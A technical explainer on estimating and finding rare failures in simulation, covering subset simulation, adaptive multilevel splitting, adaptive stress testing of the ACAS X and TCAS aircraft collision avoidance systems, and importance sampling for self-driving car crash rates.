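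For the normal variable that fails above 6, the levels are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20, 5.61 and 6.00. Each level reduces the probability by a factor of ten, so subset simulation needs nine levels where the cross-entropy method needed four rounds. But subset simulation makes no assumption about the shape of the failure region, although Breitung showed in 2019 that it still gives a wrong probability with some score functions.

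### Moving the survivors

The random walk in step 3 is an example of Markov chain Monte Carlo. A Markov chain is a sequence in which each state depends on the past only through the state just before it. Markov chain Monte Carlo designs the chain so that, in the long run, its states follow a chosen target distribution. Such chains normally need a burn-in, an initial stretch that the user discards because the chain has not yet settled. Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*, explain why subset simulation can skip the burn-in. The survivors are already draws from the target distribution, so every later state is one too. The states of a chain resemble each other, though, so ten runs from a chain contain less information than ten independent runs.

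The oldest way to build the chain is the Metropolis algorithm of 1953, which proposes a candidate by adding a random step to every input at once. The candidate passes the first test if its density under the base distribution is higher than the current state's. Otherwise, it passes with a probability equal to the ratio of its density to the current state's. Subset simulation adds a second test, in which the program runs the simulator on the candidate and rejects it if the score is below the level. If the candidate fails either test, the chain stays at the current state and counts it again.

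With a thousand inputs, almost no candidate passes the first test. The squares of n independent standard normal numbers sum to about n, and adding another standard normal number to each raises the sum to about 2n. Because the density is proportional to exp(−½ × the sum of squares), a candidate's density is typically about e^(−n/2) times that of its starting point. Papaioannou and colleagues use steps of this size to illustrate the problem. Averaged over starting points from the base distribution, the chance of passing the first test is 70% with one input, 14% with ten, about two in a million with a hundred, and about 10⁻⁵⁰ with a thousand. With a thousand inputs, the chain therefore almost always repeats its starting point nine times.

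Smaller steps don't solve this. With a thousand inputs and steps of 0.05, about 43% of candidates pass the first test. But after nine moves a typical input has shifted by only about 0.1, so all ten runs in the chain simulate nearly the same earthquake.

Au and Beck fix this by applying the first test to each input separately. The program proposes a new value for each input and accepts or rejects it by comparing that input's density at the new and current values. With steps of one standard deviation, about 70% of the inputs change, whether there are ten or ten thousand. The probability that none change shrinks geometrically with the number of inputs. This stage takes almost no computation because it uses only the known densities of the inputs. The program then combines the resulting values and runs the simulator once to check whether the score is still above the level.

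The result is still a correct sample. In the first stage, if the chain starts from the base distribution, it moves from any input list A to any other list B as often as from B to A. Rejecting candidates below the level removes all moves across it in both directions. The remaining moves still balance, so the restricted base distribution is unchanged. Beck and Zuev note that requiring independent inputs is no real limitation, because simulations of correlated shaking already start from independent numbers.

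Papaioannou and colleagues later simplified the move for normal inputs. In the version that Ullmann and Papaioannou use, the candidate for each input is

0.8 × current value + 0.6 × a fresh standard normal number.

Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a standard normal input stays standard normal, so the first test is unnecessary. Papaioannou and colleagues report that the basic version of this move is as accurate and efficient as the older algorithms.

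The score test still limits how far a chain can move. For the linear oscillator at a single instant, displacement is a weighted sum of the inputs, so this move changes it exactly as it would change a single input. At the final stage, a typical run has a displacement of 5.8 standard deviations, and its candidates must exceed 5.61 to pass. They centre on 0.8 × 5.8, or about 4.6, and only about 6% of all candidates at this stage pass. With coefficients of 0.98 and 0.2 instead, more than half pass, but each differs less from its predecessor. Papaioannou and colleagues therefore added a second version that adjusts the size of the move during the calculation, and found that it made subset simulation more accurate without extra simulator runs.

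### What nine levels cost

The first level takes N runs. Each later level takes only 0.9N, because the survivors' scores are already known. For p = 10⁻⁹ and N = 1,000, the total is 1,000 + 8 × 900 = 8,200 runs.

How accurate is the result? At each level the method estimates a probability of about 0.1 from 1,000 runs. If those runs were independent, the formula for plain Monte Carlo would give a relative error of

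√(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)) = 0.095.

For a product of independent estimates with small errors, the squared relative errors add. Nine levels therefore give a relative error of √(9 × 0.009), or about 0.28. This is accurate enough to distinguish 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁸ but not from 1.2 × 10⁻⁹.

Correlation within the chains makes the error larger. Papaioannou and colleagues multiply the squared error of each level after the first by 1 + γ. For chains of ten states,

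γ = 2 × Σ (1 − k/10) r(k), summed over k from 1 to 9,

where r(k) is the correlation between passing the next level at one state and passing it k states later. If the states are independent, γ is 0. If the chain never moves, every r(k) is 1 and γ is 9, so that ten states count as one. Suppose that the correlation is one half between neighbouring states and halves again with each further step. Then γ is 1.6, and the error of the nine-level estimate rises from 0.28 to 0.44.

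The levels also depend on one another, since the samples that pass one level are the starting points for the next. If an unrepresentative group passes an early level, the samples generated from it can bias all the later factors in the same direction. OpenTURNS describes two bounds that Au and Beck derived for the combined error. Treating the levels as independent gives the lower bound, which is 0.28 for nine levels of 1,000 independent runs. The upper bound assumes that the levels' errors are perfectly correlated, so the nine errors of 0.095 add up to 0.85. OpenTURNS describes the lower bound as a reasonable approximation in practice, but Papaioannou and colleagues warn that it is usually too optimistic. Repeating the whole calculation several times measures the scatter directly but multiplies the amount of computation.

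A small bias also arises from the dependence between levels and from choosing the levels with the same runs used to estimate the probabilities. According to Papaioannou and colleagues, it shrinks in proportion to 1/N and is negligible next to the random error.

The same formulas show how the cost grows as failures become rarer. Write p₀ for the fraction carried over, one tenth so far. The number of levels L is about ln(1/p)/ln(1/p₀). Ignoring the slightly smaller error of the first level, the squared relative error of the estimate is about

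L × (1 − p₀)(1 + γ)/(N p₀).

To keep this at a target ε², the number of runs per level must be

N = L × (1 − p₀)(1 + γ)/(p₀ε²),

which is proportional to L. The calculation has L levels of roughly (1 − p₀)N new runs each, so the total is proportional to L², and therefore to the square of ln(1/p). One factor of L comes from having more levels, and the other from needing more accuracy at each of them because their errors accumulate. Plain Monte Carlo needs a number of runs proportional to 1/p.

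The table gives the number of runs needed for a 10% error. The third column assumes independent runs within each level, and the fourth uses the example with γ = 1.6. Both columns treat the levels as independent of one another.

| p | Levels | Independent runs | Correlated chains | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 7,600 | 16,000 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 30,000 | 69,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 66,000 | 161,000 | 10¹¹ |
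| 10⁻¹² | 12 | 118,000 | 290,000 | 10¹⁴ |

When the failure probability falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, plain sampling needs a million times as many model runs, while subset simulation needs about four times as many. This logarithmic growth depends on γ staying roughly constant as the levels rise. If the chains move less and less freely near failure, the number of runs grows faster than the table shows.

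Subset simulation still needs more runs than importance sampling with a good proposal. For a single normal variable, the cross-entropy method needed only about 5,000 evaluations and had a slightly smaller error. OpenTURNS lists the number of runs among subset simulation's drawbacks, because some importance samplers need fewer. Subset simulation has the advantage on problems like the yielding building, where nobody knows a good proposal and fitting one would involve thousands of parameters.

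Carrying over more than a tenth of the runs adds levels but reduces the error at each. For independent runs, the formula above gives a total of 1.53 × [ln(1/p)]²/ε² runs for a fraction of 0.1 and 1.13 × [ln(1/p)]²/ε² for 0.3, about a quarter fewer. Papaioannou and colleagues cite 2012 work by Zuev and others showing that fractions between 0.1 and 0.3 are about equally efficient in practice.

Finding a failure takes far fewer runs than estimating p to within 10%. With 1,000 runs per level, each run in the group above the sixth level has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, so the first failure should appear after about 6,400 to 7,300 runs. The cross-entropy method was faster, usually finding one within 3,000. But a search that doesn't need an accurate probability can use much smaller groups. With 100 runs per level, nine levels take 820 runs, and about ten of the last hundred should be failures.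 If the 820 runs were drawn independently, the chance of getting any failures would be less than one in a million. With a fixed group size, the number of runs needed to reach failure is proportional to ln(1/p) instead of its square. Very small groups are risky, however. A hundred runs leave only ten survivors, and if none is near the main failure region, the search may end up in a minor one or get stuck.

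Some runs can also take more computation than others. Ullmann and Papaioannou consider a damaged underground store of radioactive waste, where failure means that radioactive particles reach the edge of a safety zone too soon. Each run solves equations for groundwater flow on a grid, and a finer grid takes more computation. Their method uses coarse grids at the early levels, where a rough travel time is enough to pick out the runs closer to failure, and finer grids as it approaches failure. The chains still need no burn-in as long as every run that passes a level on the finer grid would also have passed the previous level on the coarser one. A different score could break this condition, since a run might look safe on the coarser grid and dangerous on the finer one.

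### Removing one run at a time

Subset simulation discards 90% of its runs at every level. Adaptive multilevel splitting, a method in the same family that Cérou and Guyader proposed in 2007, removes only the worst run at each step in its most gradual form. OpenTURNS lists this form as the "last particle algorithm", after a 2011 paper by Guyader and colleagues.

The method starts with N runs from the base distribution. It removes the run with the lowest score and makes that score the new level. To bring the number back to N, it copies one of the survivors at random and moves the copy with a Markov chain that stays above the level. It repeats this until every run has failed. Each removal raises the level past about one N-th of the remaining probability, so after K removals the estimate is

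(1 − 1/N)^K.

In the ideal case, where every replacement is an independent draw from the base distribution above the current level, a short calculation gives the exact error. It replaces each score s with T = −ln P(score > s), where P(score > s) is the probability that a random run scores above s. If the score varies continuously, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across random runs, so T has an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the simulator. A run fails when T exceeds ln(1/p).

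The lowest of N independent exponential variables with mean 1 is exponential with mean 1/N. Once the program removes it, the memoryless property applies: the amounts by which the other values of T exceed the new level are again exponential with mean 1, and so is that of the replacement. Every removal therefore raises the level by an independent exponential amount with mean 1/N. The number of removals needed to reach ln(1/p) then follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), and averaging the estimate over this distribution gives

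exp(−N ln(1/p) × 1/N) = p.

The ideal estimate is unbiased for any N. Averaging its square in the same way gives a squared relative error of p^(−1/N) − 1, which is close to ln(1/p)/N when N is large.

For p = 10⁻⁹, ln(1/p) is 20.7, so with 1,000 runs the method makes about 20,700 replacements on average and has an error of 14%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 2,100 runs and 43,000 replacements, or 45,000 simulator runs in total if each replacement takes one. Subset simulation needed 66,000 under equally ideal conditions. For a given error, the number of simulator runs is again proportional to the square of ln(1/p), but the constant falls from 1.53 to about 1, which is the limit of the earlier formula as the fraction carried over approaches 1.

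The proof that the estimate is unbiased requires two conditions. First, the score must be continuous, so that two runs never tie. A score that counts broken components produces many ties, and if several runs share the lowest value, the program has to remove all of them and multiply the estimate by the fraction that remains. Second, each replacement must be independent of the survivors. A copy that has made only one move still closely resembles its parent. Making ten moves per replacement would bring the copy closer to independence, but would also raise the number of runs needed for a 10% error from 45,000 to more than 400,000.

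Removing one run at a time also leaves little to compute in parallel, because each replacement has to wait for the level set by the previous removal. In subset simulation, 100 processors can each extend one of the 100 chains at the same time. Removing a few dozen runs per step is a compromise that keeps most of the gradual method's accuracy while letting processors work in parallel.

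## Adaptive stress testing of an aircraft collision avoidance system

Subset simulation treats the random inputs of a run as one long list and changes the whole list at once. When a run unfolds over time, a search can instead choose the inputs step by step and learn which choices lead towards failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced such a method, called adaptive stress testing, to look for near collisions between simulated aircraft. It searches for the most likely failure and doesn't estimate p.

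The United States and many other countries require large transport and cargo aircraft to carry a collision avoidance system. The established system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS X) to replace it, partly because TCAS would issue far too many unnecessary alerts in busier skies. Both systems track nearby aircraft and issue an advisory about 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. A typical advisory is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The system can later strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction.

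The failure event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No system can rule this out, because pilots take several seconds to respond, sensors are noisy, and warning early enough to prevent every near collision would also interrupt many safe flights. A search for any failure, however unlikely, could always produce one by making an aircraft dive into another just as they pass. Developers learn little from such a case, because they need to know which failures are likely enough to justify the extra alerts needed to prevent them.

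### How the reward selects the likeliest failure

In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm called the adversary controls the simulator's randomness. At each time step t, the simulator is in state s_t and the adversary picks a disturbance x_t, such as a pilot's turn or change of climb rate. The base distribution gives this disturbance a density p(x_t | s_t), and the density of the whole path is the product of these densities over all steps. The aim is to find the path to failure with the highest density.

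Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, turn this into a problem for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The adversary receives log p(x_t | s_t) at every step. At the end it receives a fixed reward R if the run failed, or loses the miss distance d if it did not. The total is therefore

Σ log p(x_t | s_t) + R for a run that fails,

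Σ log p(x_t | s_t) − d for a run that does not.

The sum of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the product, so the failing run with the highest total also has the highest density. The miss distance matters only before the search has found a failure, when it separates near misses from runs in which the aircraft stayed far apart.

Suppose that 36 gusts push an aircraft sideways. Each gust is an independent standard normal number, and the aircraft fails if they add up to 36 or more. Their sum has a standard deviation of 6, so failure is a six-standard-deviation event with probability p = 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Apart from a constant, the log-density of a sequence of gusts is minus half the sum of their squares. A single gust of 36, with the rest at zero, lowers the log-density by 648 from its maximum. Thirty-six gusts of 1 lower it by only 18, the least of any failing sequence, so the most likely failure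 is a steady push by gusts of ordinary size.

R has to be large enough that the likeliest failure scores higher than any path that doesn't fail. In the gust example, let d be the amount by which the sum falls short of 36. A path with no gusts then scores −36 and the likeliest failure scores R − 18, so failing is better even if R is zero. But if d is recorded in units ten times larger, the path with no gusts scores −3.6. If R is still zero, the best score is −3.42, from gusts of 0.1 that stop far short of failure. R must exceed about 15 for the likeliest failure to score highest.

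The failures that Lee and colleagues describe have total log-densities between about −43 and −8. If d is in feet, as the plotted rewards suggest, a difference of a few dozen feet outweighs that total. The search then looks almost entirely for closeness until it finds a failure, and for likelihood afterwards. The log-density term keeps the search near plausible inputs, as the importance weights do in the cross-entropy method.

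### Controlling only the random seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal memory, so the search could neither read the system's state nor reset it to an earlier moment. Lee and colleagues therefore controlled the simulator through random seeds. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. At each simulated second, the adversary passes a new seed to the simulator, which uses it to draw the disturbances from the base distribution. The simulator returns their probability density, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. To revisit a moment, the search restarts the encounter and replays the same seeds.

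The adversary chooses the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs also use to play Go. Each node of the tree is a sequence of seeds from the start of the encounter, and each iteration simulates one complete encounter:

1. Start at the root and follow seeds that are already in the tree. At each node, pick the seed with the largest value of Q + c√(ln N/n). Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has chosen the seed there, and c is a constant.
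2. If a node has fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds, try a new random one instead.
3. On reaching a sequence that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the encounter with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the run if its total reward is the highest so far.

The square root in step 1 is large for seeds that the search has seldom tried, so the search occasionally returns to them. Step 2 limits how often the search tries a new seed, so that it also gathers information about the old ones. After 2,000 iterations, it has tried about 320 seeds for the first second of the encounter.

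Neighbouring seeds give unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot improve a seed by adjusting it slightly. It also cannot choose an extreme disturbance directly, because every seed yields a random draw from the base distribution. It reaches rare encounters by keeping promising initial sequences of seeds and trying new continuations, much as splitting does. NASA's open-source toolbox AdaStress also supports simulators that let the search set the random variables directly.

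This kind of tree search converges to the best path as the number of iterations approaches infinity. With only two thousand iterations, the "most likely failure" is only the most likely one the search found.

### Near collisions in simulated encounters

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X in encounters of up to 50 seconds between two aircraft that both carried it. The starting positions and the pilots' intended manoeuvres came from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar data from across US airspace. Simulated pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. The sensors had no noise, so the adversary could influence only how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory.

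The search ran for 2,000 iterations on each of 100 encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the first pilot responded. That pilot then started to climb from below the other aircraft, and when ACAS X reversed the advisory, the pilot's delay left too little time. Other failures involved fast turns, steep descents or pilots who briefly flew against their advisory, and most had several causes.

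Some of these failures are even less likely in reality than in the model. In a few encounters, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass. Real pilots would already have received a traffic alert, which the simulator does not model. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a related problem with the method in general, which tends to find failures that no system could have avoided and to find the same types repeatedly.

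The search ran 1,000 iterations on each of 100 encounters between three aircraft and found failures in 25 of them. Each encounter began with the aircraft spaced evenly around a circle and heading for its centre. Several of the failures exposed a weakness in how the systems coordinate. When one aircraft's system issues an advisory, it sends a message to the others so that two aircraft do not both climb or both descend. But these messages coordinate only one pair at a time. With three aircraft, A may have to climb to avoid B while B climbs to avoid C and C climbs to avoid A. Each aircraft is then told to climb to avoid one aircraft and descend to avoid the other.

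Normally only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others go around it. In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and ACAS X told them all to hold the same vertical rate, so they kept closing horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The search rediscovered it without any information about the coordination rules.

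### How rare the failures were

Lee and colleagues give the altitude-crossing failure a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A density depends on the units of measurement, so this figure doesn't mean that the failure happens once in 2 × 10¹⁷ encounters. If each of two aircraft draws a new climb rate every second for 36 seconds, measuring the rates in feet per minute instead of feet per second divides the density by 60⁷², or about 10¹²⁸, without changing the encounter. The density of a single path also doesn't indicate how large p is. In the gust example, the most likely failing path has a density of 6.5 × 10⁻²³, while p is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

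Lee and colleagues call the density an unnormalised measure of likelihood. It can rank failures that start from the same position and last equally long. Comparisons between other encounters are less reliable, because the density is a product of more factors when an encounter is longer or involves more aircraft.

The 18% is also not a failure rate, because Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions from a distribution designed to produce dangerous encounters, then held each one fixed throughout its search. In the other 82 encounters, either no failure was possible or the search missed one, and the result does not show which.

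Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues compared the tree search with plain Monte Carlo by giving both the same computing time on a laptop, and they plot the results in the journal version for budgets of up to about 2,500 seconds. The tree search found failures in more encounters as the budget grew, while plain Monte Carlo found none in any of the 100. Zero out of 100 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%. The tree search succeeded in 18% of encounters in the main experiment, so it was at least six times as successful. The real advantage may be thousands of times larger, but this experiment cannot measure it.

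In separate simulations of about six million encounters based on the Lincoln Laboratory model, a later version of ACAS X had a failure rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for TCAS. In another set of 75 million encounters, the rates were 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. Plain sampling can easily measure failures this common, since it needs about 600,000 runs to estimate the first rate to within 10%. The developers needed a directed search to find and understand failures from particular starting positions, not to measure the average risk.

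These rates are hard to reconcile with the laptop experiment. The main tree search made 200,000 runs. At a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, that many plain Monte Carlo runs would produce about 35 failures on average, yet plain Monte Carlo found none. It may have made fewer runs, or the prototype may have failed less often in Lee and colleagues' simulator, which had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed. Or most failures may come from a few very dangerous starting positions that were not among the 100. Without an estimate of p for each starting position, we can't tell how far below 1/p the 2,000 iterations were.

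### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not

A regulator replacing one system with another wants to know whether the new one introduces failures that the old one would have prevented. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues extended the method to look for such failures in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). They ran two copies of the simulator side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gave both the same seeds, so the pilots in the two copies fly identically until the systems give different advice. For ACAS X, a failure adds R to the adversary's reward, and a run without one subtracts the miss distance d. For TCAS, the signs are reversed, so a failure subtracts R and a run without one adds d. The reward also includes the log-densities from both simulators, as before.

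In the full study, Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the roles, 39 paths ended in a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Paths from the same encounter may be nearly identical, so the number of separate encounters is more informative.

| Failure sought | Encounters searched | Iterations for each | Encounters with a failure | Iterations per failing encounter |
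|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 | 11,000 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 | 4,000 |
| ACAS X but not TCAS | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 | 810,000 |
| TCAS but not ACAS X | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 | 370,000 |

Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that the comparison favoured ACAS X, as earlier Monte Carlo studies had. The evidence is fairly weak on its own, because a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would arise by chance about one time in twenty if both searches were equally likely to succeed. The counts also depend on how easily the search can find each system's failures, not only on how common they are.

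ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second and could not level off in time after the advisory. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted both pilots earlier and kept the aircraft apart. In one TCAS failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times because TCAS reversed its advisories and each response came after the situation had changed. ACAS X issued its advisory slightly earlier in that encounter and did not change it. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, and the results contributed to the certification case. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

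### Learned adversaries for small drones

Tree search has to start over for every encounter, because its seed sequences don't carry over to other starting positions. A neural network that chooses disturbances according to the current situation can reuse what it has learned. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (2022), trained one to test ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that makes disturbances more probable if they earned more reward than expected, but limits how far the network can change in each update. The network performed significantly better than tree search.

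Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, report that a learned adversary caused a failure in 97% of its attempts. They also changed the adversary's reward at each step to the amount by which the aircraft moved closer to failure, which is negative if they moved away. These rewards add up to the starting distance from failure minus the final distance, so the total differs only by a constant from a single penalty at the end, but the adversary learns sooner which steps helped.

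They then estimated the probability of failure by using the learned adversary as a proposal distribution for importance sampling. Some draws came from the base distribution and the rest from a copy of it centred on the adversary's choice. They tried this on a simplified runway problem with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million sampling runs, the estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 2 × 10¹³ runs for the same accuracy. But the sampling took 400 times as many runs as the training, and the standard error was still about a third of the true probability. An adversary trained to find the most likely failure may not cover the others well.

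### Later uses and missing distances

Other researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to other systems. Moss and colleagues (2020) used it to test the trajectory predictions of flight management systems, and the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) also lists self-driving cars and language models. The review cautions that stress tests give no guarantees because they do not cover every scenario.

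The advantage of directed search over random sampling depends on how rare the failures are. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, tested a learned system that keeps aircraft apart by adjusting their speeds. Their adversary controlled the speed of one or more of 30 aircraft. When it controlled one aircraft, an average of 2.02 aircraft per test came into conflict, compared with 1.20 when that aircraft changed speed at random. With five aircraft, the averages were 5.30 and 5.20. Random actions already caused so many conflicts that a directed search could add little. The adversary's reward also had no likelihood term, so the search did not favour probable failures.

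Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply the method to ships. An earlier version, with one adversarial ship, found only near collisions. The new version controls several ships and chooses points along their routes instead of steering them continuously, which avoids implausible weaving. The internal state of some parts of the simulator is not visible, so the adversary is a network with a memory of earlier observations. The trained adversary remained effective when they switched to another version of the collision avoidance system.

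The aircraft and ship searches all used a distance to guide them. Without one, the log-density term can lead the search away from failure. In the gust example, an adversary that has not yet found a failure gets the highest reward by making every gust zero. Koren and Kochenderfer studied this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), using a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.

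In an easy scenario with a distance penalty, deep reinforcement learning, tree search and a third method called go-explore all found collisions quickly. Deep reinforcement learning found the most likely ones. In a harder scenario without the penalty, it found none in 100 iterations, while the other two still found collisions. When Koren and Kochenderfer halved the time step, which doubled the number of choices in a run from 50 to 100, only go-explore still found collisions. It keeps an archive of points it has reached, returns to one by replaying the disturbances that led to it, and explores from there.

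The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the distance penalty, because the pedestrian also started farther away in the harder scenarios. In the easy one, average behaviour was enough to cause a collision. The effect of run length is clearer. Increasing the run from 50 to 100 steps was alone enough to prevent tree search from finding a failure, since the starting positions were the same and neither scenario had a penalty.

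## Crash rates of self-driving cars in simulation

The developers of ACAS X could measure its failure rate by plain sampling and needed a directed search only to find particular failures. For self-driving cars, measuring the rate is a large part of the difficulty. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how many miles of road testing it would take. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that driverless cars have no fatal crash at all during their tests. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, they must cover n miles, where

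(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05.

The answer is 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, again with 95% confidence, requires 96 deaths, which is consistent with the rule that a relative error of 10% needs about 100 failures. At the human death rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many deaths, which would take 400 years.

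Commercial fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars. Three thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about five months, though 8.8 billion would take 13 years. Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, about 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough for 95% confidence. But developers keep changing the software, which weakens the evidence from miles driven with earlier versions, and the driving puts other road users at risk.

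Testing a self-driving car in simulation endangers no one, but if the simulator is accurate, a car that crashes once in a million miles on the road also crashes about once in a million simulated miles. Several research groups have therefore applied importance sampling to simulated traffic.

### Three variables and a lane change

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, studied one situation, in which a human driver changes lanes and cuts in front of an automated car. They had recordings of 403,581 lane changes around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and built their base distribution from the 173,692 in which the gap between the cars was closing. Its three random inputs, all taken when the lane-changing car crosses the lane marking, are that car's speed, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed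 at which it is shrinking.

Zhao and colleagues took the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, which puts the dangerous cut-ins in the upper tail. A Pareto distribution fitted the reciprocal of the gap well, and an exponential distribution did the same for the reciprocal of the time to collision. Their automated car was a computer model, patterned on a 2011 Volvo, with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. They then used the cross-entropy method to fit an exponential proposal distribution for each reciprocal, separately for low, medium and high speeds.

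In a conflict, the automated car comes within about 30 feet of the other car's rear bumper. To produce conflicts, the fitted proposals shortened the gap between the cars and hardly changed the time to collision. To produce crashes, they shortened the time to collision and hardly changed the gap, because the emergency brakes react to the time to collision.

The paper reports that this made testing 2,000 to 20,000 times faster. The ratio compares miles on the road with miles in the simulator:

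| Event | Miles of natural driving | Simulated miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Both columns give the distance needed for an 80% confidence interval that extends 20% either side of the estimate, which corresponds to a relative error of about 16%. For conflicts, plain Monte Carlo needed 5,900 simulated lane changes and importance sampling needed 364, about 16 times fewer. The rest of the reported ratio, a factor of about 170, comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes. The Ann Arbor cars met a lane change with a closing gap every 7.64 miles, while each simulated one lasted about 0.045 miles. Plain Monte Carlo can also skip the driving in between, so importance sampling accounts for only the factor of 16.

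Learning the conflict proposal took ten rounds of 100 lane changes. With those 1,000 runs added to the 364, importance sampling needed about 4 times fewer runs than plain sampling, instead of 16 times fewer. It did better on crashes, which are much rarer. The 47.1 million natural miles contain about 6.2 million lane changes, and the precision target implies that about one in 150,000 of them ended in a crash. If the crash runs were as long as the conflict runs, the 4,020 miles simulated with importance sampling amount to about 89,000 runs, 70 times fewer than plain sampling. Each learning round for crashes used 500 lane changes, so even ten rounds would add only 5,000 runs.

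### A whole driving system on a simulated highway

Adjusting only two inputs was an easy task for the cross-entropy method. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used it to adjust about 500. They simulated a complete driving system, including its interpretation of sensor data, among five other cars on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They scored each run by its shortest time to collision, so a lower score meant more danger.

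Most of the random inputs described how the other cars drove. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in public recordings of the same highway. During training, another network rated how closely each imitator's driving resembled the recordings, and the imitator adjusted to raise its rating. The researchers then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the imitators' last layer. Every run drew new weights from this distribution, which gave the other cars a slightly different style of driving. The remaining inputs were the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds.

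The researchers kept the proposals close to the base distribution. The mean of each network weight could move by at most 0.01, its spread could not change, and the distributions of the starting conditions had to stay within set limits. Even small shifts in hundreds of inputs can make the importance weights extremely uneven, which causes numerical errors. Large shifts would also have produced drivers unlike any human. The method produced only 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, probably largely because proposals this close to normal traffic cannot make danger very common.

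O'Kelly and colleagues chose the method's settings using a driving system without a camera, which runs faster in simulation. The table gives the estimated probability, in units of 10⁻⁵, that this system's time to collision falls below each of four thresholds, with standard errors. The last row is a calculation that is not part of their results.

| Method | 0.14 s | 0.15 s | 0.19 s | 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
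| Plain, 1.3 million runs | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 8.06 ± 0.79 | 133 ± 3.2 | 186 ± 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 1.98 ± 0.89 | 6.61 ± 1.5 | 108 ± 9.5 | 164 ± 14 |
| Plain, 100,000 runs | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 132 ± 11.5 | 185 ± 13.6 |
| Plain, 600,000 runs (expected error) | ± 0.45 | ± 1.2 | ± 4.7 | ± 5.6 |

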